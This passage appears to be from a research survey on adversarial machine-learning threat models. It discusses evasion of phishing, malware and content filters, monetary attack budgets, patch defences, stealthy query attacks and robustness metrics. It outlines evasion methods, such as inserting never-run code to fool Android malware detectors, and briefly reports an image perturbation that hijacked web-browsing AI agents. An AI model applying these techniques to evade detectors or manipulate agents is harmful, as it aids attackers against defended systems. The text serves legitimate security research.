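Only the last layer resembles the model in the norm-ball game. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The last layer still matters because ordinary users with genuine accounts also post prohibited pictures, and they pass the other three layers without trying to evade them.

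A contest in 2021 came closer to the academic setting. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change their code so that seven detectors rated them harmless, without changing how the pages looked in a browser. They could see each detector's score but not its workings. Four teams succeeded on all ten pages against all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, but that measure is misleading in this competition. The winning team of two made the fewest queries but submitted its last entry on day 42, while one person working alone made 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Both relied on their knowledge of web pages.

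The contest also separates how much an input changes from whether a viewer notices the change, which the norm ball combines. Contestants had to keep the pages looking the same to a viewer, but could rewrite as much of the code as they liked. A real phisher wouldn't need to preserve the page's appearance, since the victim remembers only roughly what the genuine site looks like.

Academic work had mostly studied other problems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used image data and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real system, and three gave the cost of an attack in money. The reviewers question how much the papers cover as a group but don't dispute their results.

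### What practitioners report

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 machine-learning practitioners, mostly in Europe and the United States. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems at least once.

Only five of the 24 descriptions concerned attacks specific to machine learning, and three of those were evasion, meaning inputs that cause a trained model to make a mistake. One respondent described job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two described self-driving cars that misread images and planned dangerous routes, but both doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The remaining 19 descriptions were too vague to classify or concerned data breaches and ordinary computer crime.

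Grosse and colleagues also asked why evasion was or wasn't relevant to the respondents' work. Among those who thought it irrelevant, the most common reason was that outsiders couldn't access the input data (11 answers), and seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. Those who took evasion seriously mostly mentioned its effect on performance, and in six answers they described it as a fault in the model rather than a security problem.

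A survey of attacks can count only those that someone noticed, and a successful evasion may leave no trace. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 271 practitioners which parts of their systems an outsider could reach. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, as the standard white-box attack requires. 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model.

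These figures measure the opportunity for attack, so they don't show that 4.1% of the models would fail under attack. They may also understate what outsiders know. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) took a model from elsewhere and trained it further on their own data. An attacker who can download the same starting model can practise on it, and attacks often carry over between related models.

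Attackers who can only send queries are constrained by how many the system allows. Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, 15.6% allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the eleven published attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed a number in that range. They conclude that research is too generous to the attacker. That seems right for systems with strict limits, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems with a higher limit or none, which about 24% of respondents reported.

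Published success rates may be too high as well. Papers have reported that query-based attacks on image classifiers succeed more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on commercial cloud services, found them less effective, and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the earlier evaluations.

### Incident data since 2025

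More recent data are consistent with this but add little direct evidence about small changes. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) analysed messages that employees of five companies had reported over ten months. Every message had passed all of the company's automatic filters. Most belonged to small campaigns, so the filters had few similar messages to learn from. Attackers can apparently evade filters by sending only a few similar messages, without optimising anything against a model.

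*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to 47 companies that sell AI systems. Journalists, users and researchers submit the entries, which cover harms including discrimination and misinformation. People are more likely to report a failure that embarrasses a company than a spam image that got past a filter, so a lack of adversarial examples in the database is weak evidence that they don't happen.

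*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It cites a 2022 study by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, as does *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), which adds that attackers can reach the same goals by ordinary hacking. The claim has become common in the literature, but much of its support still comes from that one study.

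### Cases where small changes matter

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues claimed that no real case required an indistinguishable change. People have since found new uses for small changes. An attack requires a small change only if a visible one would defeat its purpose. Otherwise, a small change is just convenient, for example because it makes the attack harder to trace.

Among attacks on deployed systems, artists' cloaks come closest to requiring a small L-p perturbation. A cloak is a faint pattern that an artist adds to a picture before publishing it, so that an image generator trained on the picture learns the wrong style. Shawn Shan and colleagues introduced the best-known tool, Glaze, in 2023. The artist wants people to enjoy the finished work, so the change can't be large, but it doesn't have to be invisible because viewers rarely have the original to compare. Artists can also choose a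 stronger setting that gives more protection but leaves more visible traces. Glaze limits the change with LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual similarity, rather than a pixel norm.

The roles are also reversed, because the person making the small change is protecting their own work, and a model that resists such changes helps whoever wants to copy it. The copier can also clean up a picture long after the artist has published it. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues found that simple processing, such as enlarging a picture with standard software, defeated Glaze and similar tools. People can cloak photographs of themselves in the same way, and the volunteers who couldn't detect changes of 4/255 were looking at faces cloaked like this.

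AI agents that browse the web look at pictures uploaded by strangers. In 2024 Chen Wu and colleagues made a barely visible change to a single product photograph on a test shopping site, which led agents to pursue the attacker's goal in up to 67% of attempts. Such a small change is convenient but not necessary, because the seller chooses the photograph. It has to look like a normal product picture to anyone who checks, but it doesn't have to match an earlier version, which makes it a non-suspicious input. If nobody checks, the seller doesn't need to hide the attack, and instructions written as text may work as well.

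An attacker has more reason to stay close to a particular picture when a person and an AI model both see it and the person may know the original. Suppose someone spreads an altered news photograph so that readers who ask an AI assistant about it get a false answer. Many readers will have seen the original, so an obvious change would give the attack away. Even then, a crop or a slight change in brightness would arouse no more suspicion than faint noise.

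Media matching systems compare uploads with a list of known files, such as copyrighted films or illegal images. Someone trying to evade a match can usually make visible changes, as the boxing pirate does, so keeping the change small is again convenient but not necessary. Smaller changes do have some value, because viewers prefer a film with less damage. They are also enough to evade some systems, as Croce and colleagues' attack on an image filter showed.

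An attacker may also want a false match, to get an innocent person into trouble. In 2021 outsiders extracted NeuralHash, Apple's planned system for recognising known abuse images, from Apple's software. Within days, others had made harmless pictures that the system matched to unrelated ones. Such a picture must not look suspicious to the victim, but the attacker can start from any harmless picture, and no one has the original to compare it with. The episode does support the standard game's assumption that attackers have full access to the model, which companies should expect when they run a model on their customers' devices.

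Ballots may be the best example of a starting point that the attacker can't choose. Someone who prints ballots that a scanner will misread has to start with the official form, which voters and election workers recognize. A conspicuous pattern on thousands of ballots would probably lead to an investigation, but the pattern can be visible as long as it passes for dirt or poor printing. Officials who become suspicious can count the paper ballots by hand.

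## Constraints based on what an attacker can do and afford

Attackers who don't have to stay close to an original still face limits. Malware has to work after its maker changes it, a stolen payment card costs money, and a website may close an account that keeps uploading banned pictures. Some threat models use limits like these instead of a maximum distance. Researchers can still search for the worst allowed change and train against it, much as they do with a norm ball.

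### Changing a program instead of its features

Many malware detectors don't work on the program itself. They work on a list of numbers, called features, that record such things as which permissions the program asks for and which functions it calls. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of possible programs the problem space and the set of possible lists the feature space. A norm ball limits changes to the list, but the attacker has to deliver a program. They therefore define an attack by four constraints on the program:

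- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the program must still do its job. No general method can decide whether two programs behave the same way, so the attacker checks this with a set of tests.
- Plausibility means that the result must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack must survive routine clean-up, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

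The attacker looks for a series of changes, of any total size, that meets all four constraints and makes the detector classify the program as harmless.

An attacker can make almost any change to a digital image's pixel values, because each pixel can be set independently and every list of valid pixel values is a picture. A list of program features, however, may not match any working program. Suppose a malware detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is above zero. A malicious app scores 1.0, and a settings screen has a weight of −1.2, so changing only that feature would lower the score to −0.2. But the code for the screen also needs a permission with a weight of 0.5, so the real app would score 0.3 and the detector would still catch it.

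Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. If the original program z has features x, the attacker wants to add δ, and the side effects are η, then the changed program T(z) has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where φ turns a program into its features. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, because it depends on the program that receives the new code.

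They also prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack exists in feature space, provided the feature-space limits are loose enough to include every real program. The reverse is true if the attacker can change any feature by any amount, as with pixels, but it is generally not true for software.

### An attack on Android malware detectors

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on DREBIN, an Android malware detector that adds up feature weights, and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. The attack goes like this:

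1. The attacker, who knows the detector completely, lists the 500 features that count most strongly towards "harmless".
2. For each feature, a program-analysis tool cuts up to five pieces of code out of harmless apps, together with everything the code needs to run.
3. The tool puts each piece into a nearly empty app to estimate its side effects.
4. The attacker picks the pieces that lower the malware's score most, skipping any that add several permissions or a dangerous one.
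5. The tool inserts the chosen pieces behind conditions that are always false but hard for analysis software to see through. The new code never runs, so the malware behaves as before.

DREBIN had detected 5,330 of the malicious test apps, and Sec-SVM had detected 4,108. Every app that the tool could modify without an error then evaded the detector that had flagged it. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds.

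Evading Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, took more than 50 feature changes on average, so it looks more robust than the unhardened one by L0 distance. But the attacker succeeded just as completely against both, and the altered apps hardly differed in size or other statistics between the two detectors. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that L-p distance overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness.

Since this attack only adds code, a defender can stop it with a monotonic classifier, which doesn't require choosing a radius. Adding a feature can never lower such a classifier's malware score, so no amount of added code makes a detected program look harmless. Inigo Incer and colleagues built a monotonic classifier for Windows malware in 2018. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, it raised many false alarms and lowered the detection rate by 13% on average. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*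 (2025) proves more generally that if no allowed transformation can turn a detector's answer from "malicious" to "benign", the detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on some set of features.

In 2020, Yizheng Chen and colleagues trained a detector for malicious PDF files whose accuracy could be proven under particular edits to a file's structure, such as inserting content from harmless documents. The proven accuracy averaged 92.27% over three kinds of edit. The detector had 99.74% accuracy on ordinary files and raised false alarms on 0.56% of harmless ones.

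Ordinary feature-space training takes less compute than training on realistic changes and is sometimes sufficient. Salijona Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2022 on text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. Depending on the task, training on unrealistic changes either protected models from realistic attacks as well as realistic training did or helped only a little. *REPLICANT* (2026) still uses Pierazzi and colleagues' four constraints, with adversarial training as the defence.

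The rule that robust accuracy must fall to zero at an unlimited radius does not carry over to malware detection, because malware has to remain malware and some programs may have no version that evades a given detector. *Phantomware* (2026) uses this to argue that no attack algorithm can guarantee success against every detector. The simplest example is a detector that flags every program, though it would be unusable in practice.

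### Rules for valid records

Loan applications and payment records are tables whose values must be consistent with each other. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) collects five datasets that have rules for this. In the data on phishing addresses, for instance, the host name can't be longer than the whole web address, and an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. The data on network traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) has 360 rules. In the credit data, the attacker can't change values that the lender calculates.

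The attack combines a version of PGD that penalises broken rules with a search that mutates records and keeps the best. If the result breaks a rule, the attack fails and the benchmark counts the model's original answer. The table gives some of the results for neural networks of different designs.

| Data and network | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
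|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 93.9% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 94.3% | 58.0% | 90.0% |
| Credit, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 73.9% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| Credit, VIME | 67.0% | 65.5% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Credit, STG | 66.4% | 15.6% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| Malware, RLN | 95.0% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% |

Adversarial training often helped without the loss of ordinary accuracy that is usual for images, but it ruined the STG network on credit data. Among networks with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules did not predict robustness to attacks that obeyed them. Simonetto and colleagues also report that ignoring the rules makes models look too robust, even though rules take options away from the attacker. The likely reason is that an attack that ignores the rules produces invalid records, which count as failures.

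The malware networks were robust even without a defence, but this is weak evidence about real malware because the attacks had to stay within an L2 radius of 0.5 as well as follow the rules. An attacker might add 50 yes-or-no features to evade Sec-SVM, which is a change of L2 size √50, or about 7.1. Simonetto and colleagues kept L2 because nobody had compared the alternatives with one another or with human judgement. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also uses fixed distances, of 0.5 for attacks and 0.3 for training.

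Someone also has to specify the rules that a valid record must follow. *CaFA* (2025) extracts them from the data with database methods, then adjusts altered records to fit them. *FraudBench* (2026) argues that existing tabular benchmarks still aren't organised around the conditions of fraud detection, where fraud is rare, companies often use decision trees instead of neural networks, and attackers differ in what they can change.

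### Budgets in money

A valid change may still be too expensive. Suppose a fraud yields 200, each change of type A costs 5, and each change of type B costs 300. An L0 ball of radius 1 allows one change of either type, but a budget of 200 allows forty changes of type A and none of type B. A radius of 40 would include all the affordable changes, but also forty changes of type B, which would cost 12,000.

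Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, turn this idea into a threat model. They ask whether raising a payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, and argue that the question has no clear answer and often doesn't matter. What matters is the attacker's expense. If c(x, x′) is the cost of turning record x into x′, the attacker's problem is

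maximise loss( f(x′), y ) over all feasible x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where ε is now an amount of money. Raising a value may cost more than lowering it, and the costs of several changes add up. The altered record doesn't have to keep its true class, as long as the attacker gets what they want.

An attacker who wants a profit will spend more on a larger fraud. With g(x) for the gain and τ for the smallest acceptable profit, each record has its own budget:

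ε(x) = g(x) − τ.

In the example, an attacker who insists on a profit of 50 can afford thirty changes of type A. If the fraud yielded 2,000 and the attacker only had to break even, they could afford six changes of type B.

Kireev and colleagues applied this to about 600,000 card payments. They assumed that faking the type of device costs $0.10, a new email domain $0.20 and a different type of payment card $20, the approximate price on darknet markets. The attacker gains the amount of the payment. Their attack changes one value at a time, choosing the change that moves the detector's score furthest per dollar. It succeeded on nearly all the records against an undefended neural network, with an average profit of $125.

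For training they needed something faster, so they replaced the set of affordable records with a slightly larger set that PGD can handle. Each category becomes a row of zeros with a single one, and the limit becomes roughly

Σ wᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where the weight wᵢ reflects the price of changing feature i. This is an L1 ball stretched according to prices, so the usual training method still works.

Kireev and colleagues trained a model with one budget for every record, which is the closest counterpart to ordinary norm-ball training in their study. They did not test norm-ball training itself. On the payment data, attackers with a fixed budget profited only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. On about 300,000 home-loan applications, where the gain is the size of the loan, the single budget gave little protection against attackers who adjust their spending to the gain. Training with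 a budget of $4,000 even increased the attackers' profit against some models.

Individual budgets worked better there. Even when the defender considered only attacks with a profit of at least $1 million, training reduced the attack success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy. Kireev and colleagues recommend individual budgets when the defender doesn't know the attacker's aim.

They also compared these models with a simpler defence, which removes every feature that the attacker can change and so makes the assumed attacks impossible. Removing these features lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on the payments, but only from 77.5% to 77.3% on a dataset of Twitter bots, which left almost no room for adversarial training to do better. On the payments, training against a budget of $30 lowered accuracy so much that removing the features would have been better.

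### Patches and viewpoints

Someone who attacks a camera by putting a sticker on an object can choose any colours but can cover only a limited area. In the patch threat model, the attacker picks a region of fixed size anywhere in the picture and fills it with anything. A 32-by-32-pixel square covers about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture and contains 3,072 colour values. The attacker can change each value by up to the full range, so the change can have an L2 size of up to 55, compared with the usual ImageNet radius of 3.

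An L0 ball that includes such patches also includes 3,072 changes scattered over the picture. Keeping the changes together makes the attack easier to stop, because the defender can cover the whole patch. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, works as follows:

1. The defender places a blank mask at a series of positions, chosen so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is.
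2. A classifier labels every masked copy. If all the labels agree, that is the answer.
3. If they disagree, the defender takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds a second mask at every position in turn. If the differing label never changes, it becomes the answer.
4. If no differing label passes this test, the majority label is the answer.

The defence provably returns the correct label for any image that the classifier labelled correctly under every pair of masks before the attack. The mask that hides the attacker's patch produces the same masked image as it would have without the patch, so at least one copy gets the correct label and a wrong label can't be unanimous in the first round. A wrong label also can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the correct label. The copy whose first mask hides the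 patch keeps the correct label under every second mask.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser correctly classifies 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet images and provably withstands any square patch covering 2% of the pixels on 62.1% of images. The leading L-infinity model also scores 62.1% on ImageNet, but its score is not proven. Neither result shows how well the model would resist the other kind of attack.

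Checking pairs of masks is slow because certifying one picture with 36 mask positions requires 666 masked copies of it. *CertMask* (2025) arranges the masks so that the work grows in proportion to their number, and claims higher accuracy than earlier certified defences, both on unaltered pictures and under attack. It leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified patch defences to classifiers that name several objects in one picture. Defences without a proof are less dependable. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks substantially bypassed existing defences.

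A sticker also has to work from more than one angle. Anish Athalye and colleagues handled this in 2017 by maximising the average loss over many simulated viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions. They 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from most angles. An attack that has to work under so many conditions is harder to create, but the attacker can use larger changes because nobody compares the turtle with an original.

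An attacker can also change only the viewpoint. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) leave the object unchanged and let the attacker choose the camera position. The inner step of their min-max problem finds a mixture of normal distributions over varied viewpoints that cause errors, and the outer step trains the classifier on views drawn from that mixture. The conference version, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), reuses difficult viewpoints across objects, since an angle that makes one object hard to recognise often does the same for another. Both papers report more robust classifiers. As with slight rotations of a picture, a norm ball large enough to contain these views would be too large to be useful.

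### Queries that raise an alarm

Counting queries, the usual measure of effort for an attacker without the model's weights, treats them all alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that queries differ in price. A social network will accept a thousand holiday photographs without complaint, but a few pictures that its filter flags as pornographic may get the account suspended. They propose the measure

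cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

Existing attacks did badly on this measure. In ImageNet tests that used each image's original class to represent forbidden content, 50% to 84% of their queries would have been flagged. RayS, the most efficient attack in the L-infinity ball, needed 328 queries to reach a median change of 8/255, and 244 of them would have been flagged.

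Many of the avoidable flagged queries come from binary search. Suppose an attacker wants to find where the filter starts flagging pictures along a path of 10,000 steps from a harmless picture to a forbidden one. Binary search takes about 14 queries, and the filter flags around half of them. Moving one step at a time from the harmless end may take thousands of queries, but only the last one is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can move 100 steps at a time until a query is flagged, then return to the last unflagged picture and move one step at a time. This takes at most 200 queries, and only two are flagged.

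Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks in this way. Against a commercial filter for sexual images, their version of RayS took 311 queries, 79 of them flagged, to find a change of 32/255. The original took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. Facebook's published rules ban a user from posting for one day after seven violations. An attacker who used each account for seven violations would need 12 accounts with the new version and 25 with the original.

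A query budget limits the attacker's search but doesn't restrict which images the attacker may submit, so researchers can combine it with any perturbation set. These experiments still used a norm ball. The budget also does not protect against an attacker who crafts an adversarial image using a similar model and submits it once, although such attacks succeed less often.

A defender can make query-based attacks harder without retraining the model. Blacklight, which Huiying Li and colleagues published in 2022, stores a short fingerprint of each picture it receives and rejects new pictures that are too similar to earlier ones, because these attacks need to send many near-copies of the same picture. It detected all eight attacks in their tests, often after a handful of queries. In 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues adapted query-based attacks to such defences by first working out how similar two queries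 could be without being rejected. This raised the attacks' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

### The difficulty of setting prices

The main objection to budgets is that defenders have to guess prices that only the attackers know. Kireev and colleagues reply that a lower bound on these prices is enough, since a model that resists an attacker with cheap tools also resists one whose tools cost more. But the defender also needs an upper bound on what the attacker can spend or gain. Cautious estimates of both enlarge the perturbation set, and the $30 budget on the payment data shows how much accuracy can be lost as a result. Kireev and colleagues name these assumptions as the main limitation of their work.

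Which attack looks best can also depend on the estimated price of a query. One of Debenedetti and colleagues' stealthy attacks in the L2 ball makes about a third fewer flagged queries than the original attack, but about 1,400 times as many harmless ones. On their ImageNet figures, the stealthy attack is cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as a harmless one. They estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's rules that the true ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so either attack could be cheaper.

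Prices also differ between applications and change over time. If the cost of change B fell from 300 to 150, an attacker with a budget of 200 could afford it, and a test result from the previous year would no longer describe the threat. By contrast, a radius of 8/255 means the same thing in every paper, which makes the norm-ball leaderboard possible. Kireev and colleagues point out, however, that choosing a radius to represent a real attacker also requires knowledge of the application.

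Debenedetti and colleagues suggest publishing both query counts so that readers can apply their own prices. This works for two prices, but an attacker can change 28 features in the home-loan data. A reader with different prices for those features would have to rerun the attack and perhaps retrain the model.

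## Losses other than worst-case misclassification

Learned distances, validity rules and money budgets all change which inputs an attacker may submit. Researchers also have to choose what counts as a mistake, how serious each mistake is, and how to turn a model's answers across a whole perturbation set into one number. In a general form, the loss of a model f is

average over x of [ Agg over x′ in S(x) of C( r(x, x′), f(x′) ) ].

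S(x) is the perturbation set around x. The reference label r(x, x′) is the label that counts as correct for the altered input x′, C is the penalty for answering f(x′) when the reference label is r(x, x′), and Agg combines the penalties over the whole set. In the standard setup, r is the dataset's label for x, C is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and Agg is the maximum. The loss is then one minus robust accuracy, which is at least 26.29% for the record CIFAR-10 model.

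### Which label counts as right

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers used three different definitions of a successful attack. With O for the oracle label, they are:

- Prediction change: the model's answer differs from its earlier one, f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- Corrupted instance: the answer differs from the original's true label, f(x′) ≠ O(x).
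- Error region: the answer is wrong for the altered input, f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

The standard game uses the corrupted-instance definition, with the dataset's label in place of O(x). Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a stricter definition that counts an attack only if the model classifies x correctly, the change leaves the oracle label the same, and the model misclassifies x′. The table applies all four definitions to a picture of a 3.

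| Answer before the attack | What the altered picture shows | Answer after the attack | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Suggala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | Error | Error | Error | Error |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Error | Error | – | – |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | – | – | Error | – |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | – | Error | Error | – |

In the second row, the model correctly follows a change of class, but this counts as an error under the standard game. The third row is an invariance error, which only the error-region definition counts. Suggala and colleagues' definition therefore avoids penalising correct answers, but it doesn't penalise a model for being too insensitive. They treat the fourth row as an ordinary mistake because the model was already wrong.

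All the definitions agree if the model classifies x correctly and the oracle label is the same throughout the perturbation set. Otherwise they can differ widely, as Diochnos and colleagues show with simple rules about rows of on-off switches. Suppose the correct output is "yes" only when switches 1 to 5 are all on, but a model has learned to output "yes" only when switches 1 to 20 are all on. The model is wrong on only about 3% of random settings. An attacker has to flip 10 switches on average to change its output, so it looks robust. But flipping about 2.5 is enough to make the output wrong, because turning on the first five switches changes the correct answer to "yes" while the model still outputs "no".

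Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. Under this definition, a model that always agrees with the oracle has no adversarial risk, while under the other two it can count as fragile. The drawback is that the error-region definition requires knowing O(x′), the oracle's label for the perturbed input. Diochnos and colleagues accept that researchers may need the other definitions as approximations, but want researchers to keep the approximation separate from the goal.

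The choice of label also affects whether robustness must cost accuracy. Suggala and colleagues consider a developer who minimises

ordinary error + λ × adversarial risk,

where the oracle is the most accurate classifier possible for the data. They prove that, for any λ of zero or more, the result is also as accurate as possible. The reason is that the oracle itself has the lowest possible ordinary error and, by their definition, no adversarial risk, so it minimises both terms at once. Under the standard definition, the proof also needs the oracle label to stay the same throughout every ball.

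This doesn't explain away the accuracy that robust models lose in practice, because the proof assumes the developer can choose any function, while real developers have limited networks and data. Diochnos and colleagues also prove that using the oracle label doesn't make robustness easy. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of random strings of n bits, an attacker who can flip about 1.17 × √n bits can reach an error from half of all strings. For 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. The two results are compatible because the second assumes that the classifier still makes some mistakes. The second result also applies only to uniformly random strings, which are very unlike photographs.

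*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) found that adversarial risk still had no universally accepted definition, and derived conditions under which several definitions are equivalent.

### How much each mistake costs

A detector that passes malware as harmless usually does more damage than one that flags a harmless program. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, put such differences into a matrix. The entry Cⱼₖ is the harm to the system's owner if an attacker makes the model read an input of class j as class k. (The budgets in the previous section measured the attacker's expenses instead.)

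In the simplest version, every entry is 0 or 1, and a picture counts as safe if no change in the norm ball can produce a class whose entry is 1. Zhang and Evans used certificates, so their robust error is the share of relevant pictures that they could not prove safe. Their training method minimises

ordinary loss + α × average of log( 1 + Σₖ Cⱼₖ × exp(−Jₖ) ),

where Jₖ is a proven lower bound on how far the score of the correct class j stays above that of class k. A change that does no harm has Cⱼₖ = 0 and drops out of the sum, so the network spends no effort on resisting it.

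They compared this with a network trained to resist every change of class. The L-infinity radius was 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Harmful mistake | Ordinary error, general training | Ordinary error, cost-sensitive | Robust error, general training | Robust error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 3.39% | 3.00% | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: 8 read as any other digit | 3.39% | 3.37% | 22.28% | 5.75% |
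| MNIST: even digit read as any other digit | 3.39% | 2.82% | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10: frog read as bird | 31.80% | 27.88% | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: dog read as any other class | 31.80% | 30.69% | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| CIFAR-10: animal read as vehicle | 31.80% | 26.65% | 16.67% | 7.42% |

The gains are generally largest when only a few kinds of mistake matter. But part of the improvement may arise because the new method has a separate term for ordinary accuracy and a weight α that Zhang and Evans tuned for each task, while the general method has neither.

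Entries other than 0 and 1 in a cost matrix can express degrees of harm. Zhang and Evans modelled a forger who wants a machine to read a larger amount on a cheque, and set the cost of reading digit i as a larger digit j at (j − i)². Reading a 1 as a 9 then costs 64, and reading it as a 2 costs 1. Cost-sensitive training lowered the average cost from 2.245 to 0.947, with almost the same ordinary error. For each picture, they added up the costs of all the harmful digits they could not rule out, then averaged these sums. A forger can obtain only one of those readings, so the maximum might be a better measure of the damage from one cheque.

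Zhang and Evans say that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no obvious matrix of real harms, so they invented their own. They also describe their networks as toy models, and their CIFAR-10 classifier is far from usable because it gets more than a quarter of ordinary pictures wrong. Weighting errors by harm doesn't depend on certificates or a norm ball. In a matrix for Goodfellow's face scanner, only the entries for people with access would need to be large.

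### Between the average and the worst change

The standard loss is the same whether one change in the set fools the model or nearly all of them do. Suppose a model's loss is 10 on 0.1% of the changes around a picture and 0.1 on the rest. The maximum is 10, while the average is 0.11. Several losses lie between the maximum and the average.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ignore a small share ρ of the changes. They choose a probability distribution over the set, such as equal probability everywhere, and count a picture as a failure only if

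P( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) > ρ.

With ρ at 1%, the picture in the example counts as a success, because only 0.1% of the changes cause an error.

This condition is hard to train on directly, so they borrow a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of cases. In the example, the worst 1% consists of 0.1% with a loss of 10 and 0.9% with a loss of 0.1, which gives 1.09. The formula is

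CVaR = minimum over u of [ u + (1/ρ) × average over δ of max(0, loss(x + δ) − u) ].

Training works as follows:

1. The developer draws random changes to each training picture and calculates the loss on each.
2. The developer adjusts the threshold u until about a share ρ of the losses are above it.
3. The developer updates the network's weights using only the changes above the threshold.

Robey and colleagues report that this takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with random changes drawn from the usual L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. In the table, "99% robust" is the share of images a model classifies correctly under at least 99% of these changes.

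| Training | Unaltered | Average random change | 99% robust | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistic model is the best of the three in the "99% robust" column, but it has almost no resistance to PGD. Its lead over the adversarially trained model comes from its higher ordinary accuracy. Its score drops about five points between the first column and the third, while the adversarially trained model's drops about two. Lowering ρ makes the method more resistant to attack but reduces its ordinary accuracy.

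Robey and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to ignore rare changes. For two classes with bell-shaped distributions in d dimensions, they compare the best ordinary error with the best probabilistic error in an L2 ball. The gap between the two shrinks like 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but doesn't shrink at ρ = 0. So in this example, nearly all the extra error from requiring robustness in high dimensions comes from a vanishingly small share of the changes.

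In 2021 Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had proposed a sliding scale that doesn't ignore any changes:

( average over δ of loss(x + δ)^q )^(1/q).

This is the L-p norm formula applied to the losses instead of the pixels, so it works with any perturbation set. It equals the average at q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. In the example above, it gives 0.33 for q = 2, 5.0 for q = 10 and 9.3 for q = 100.

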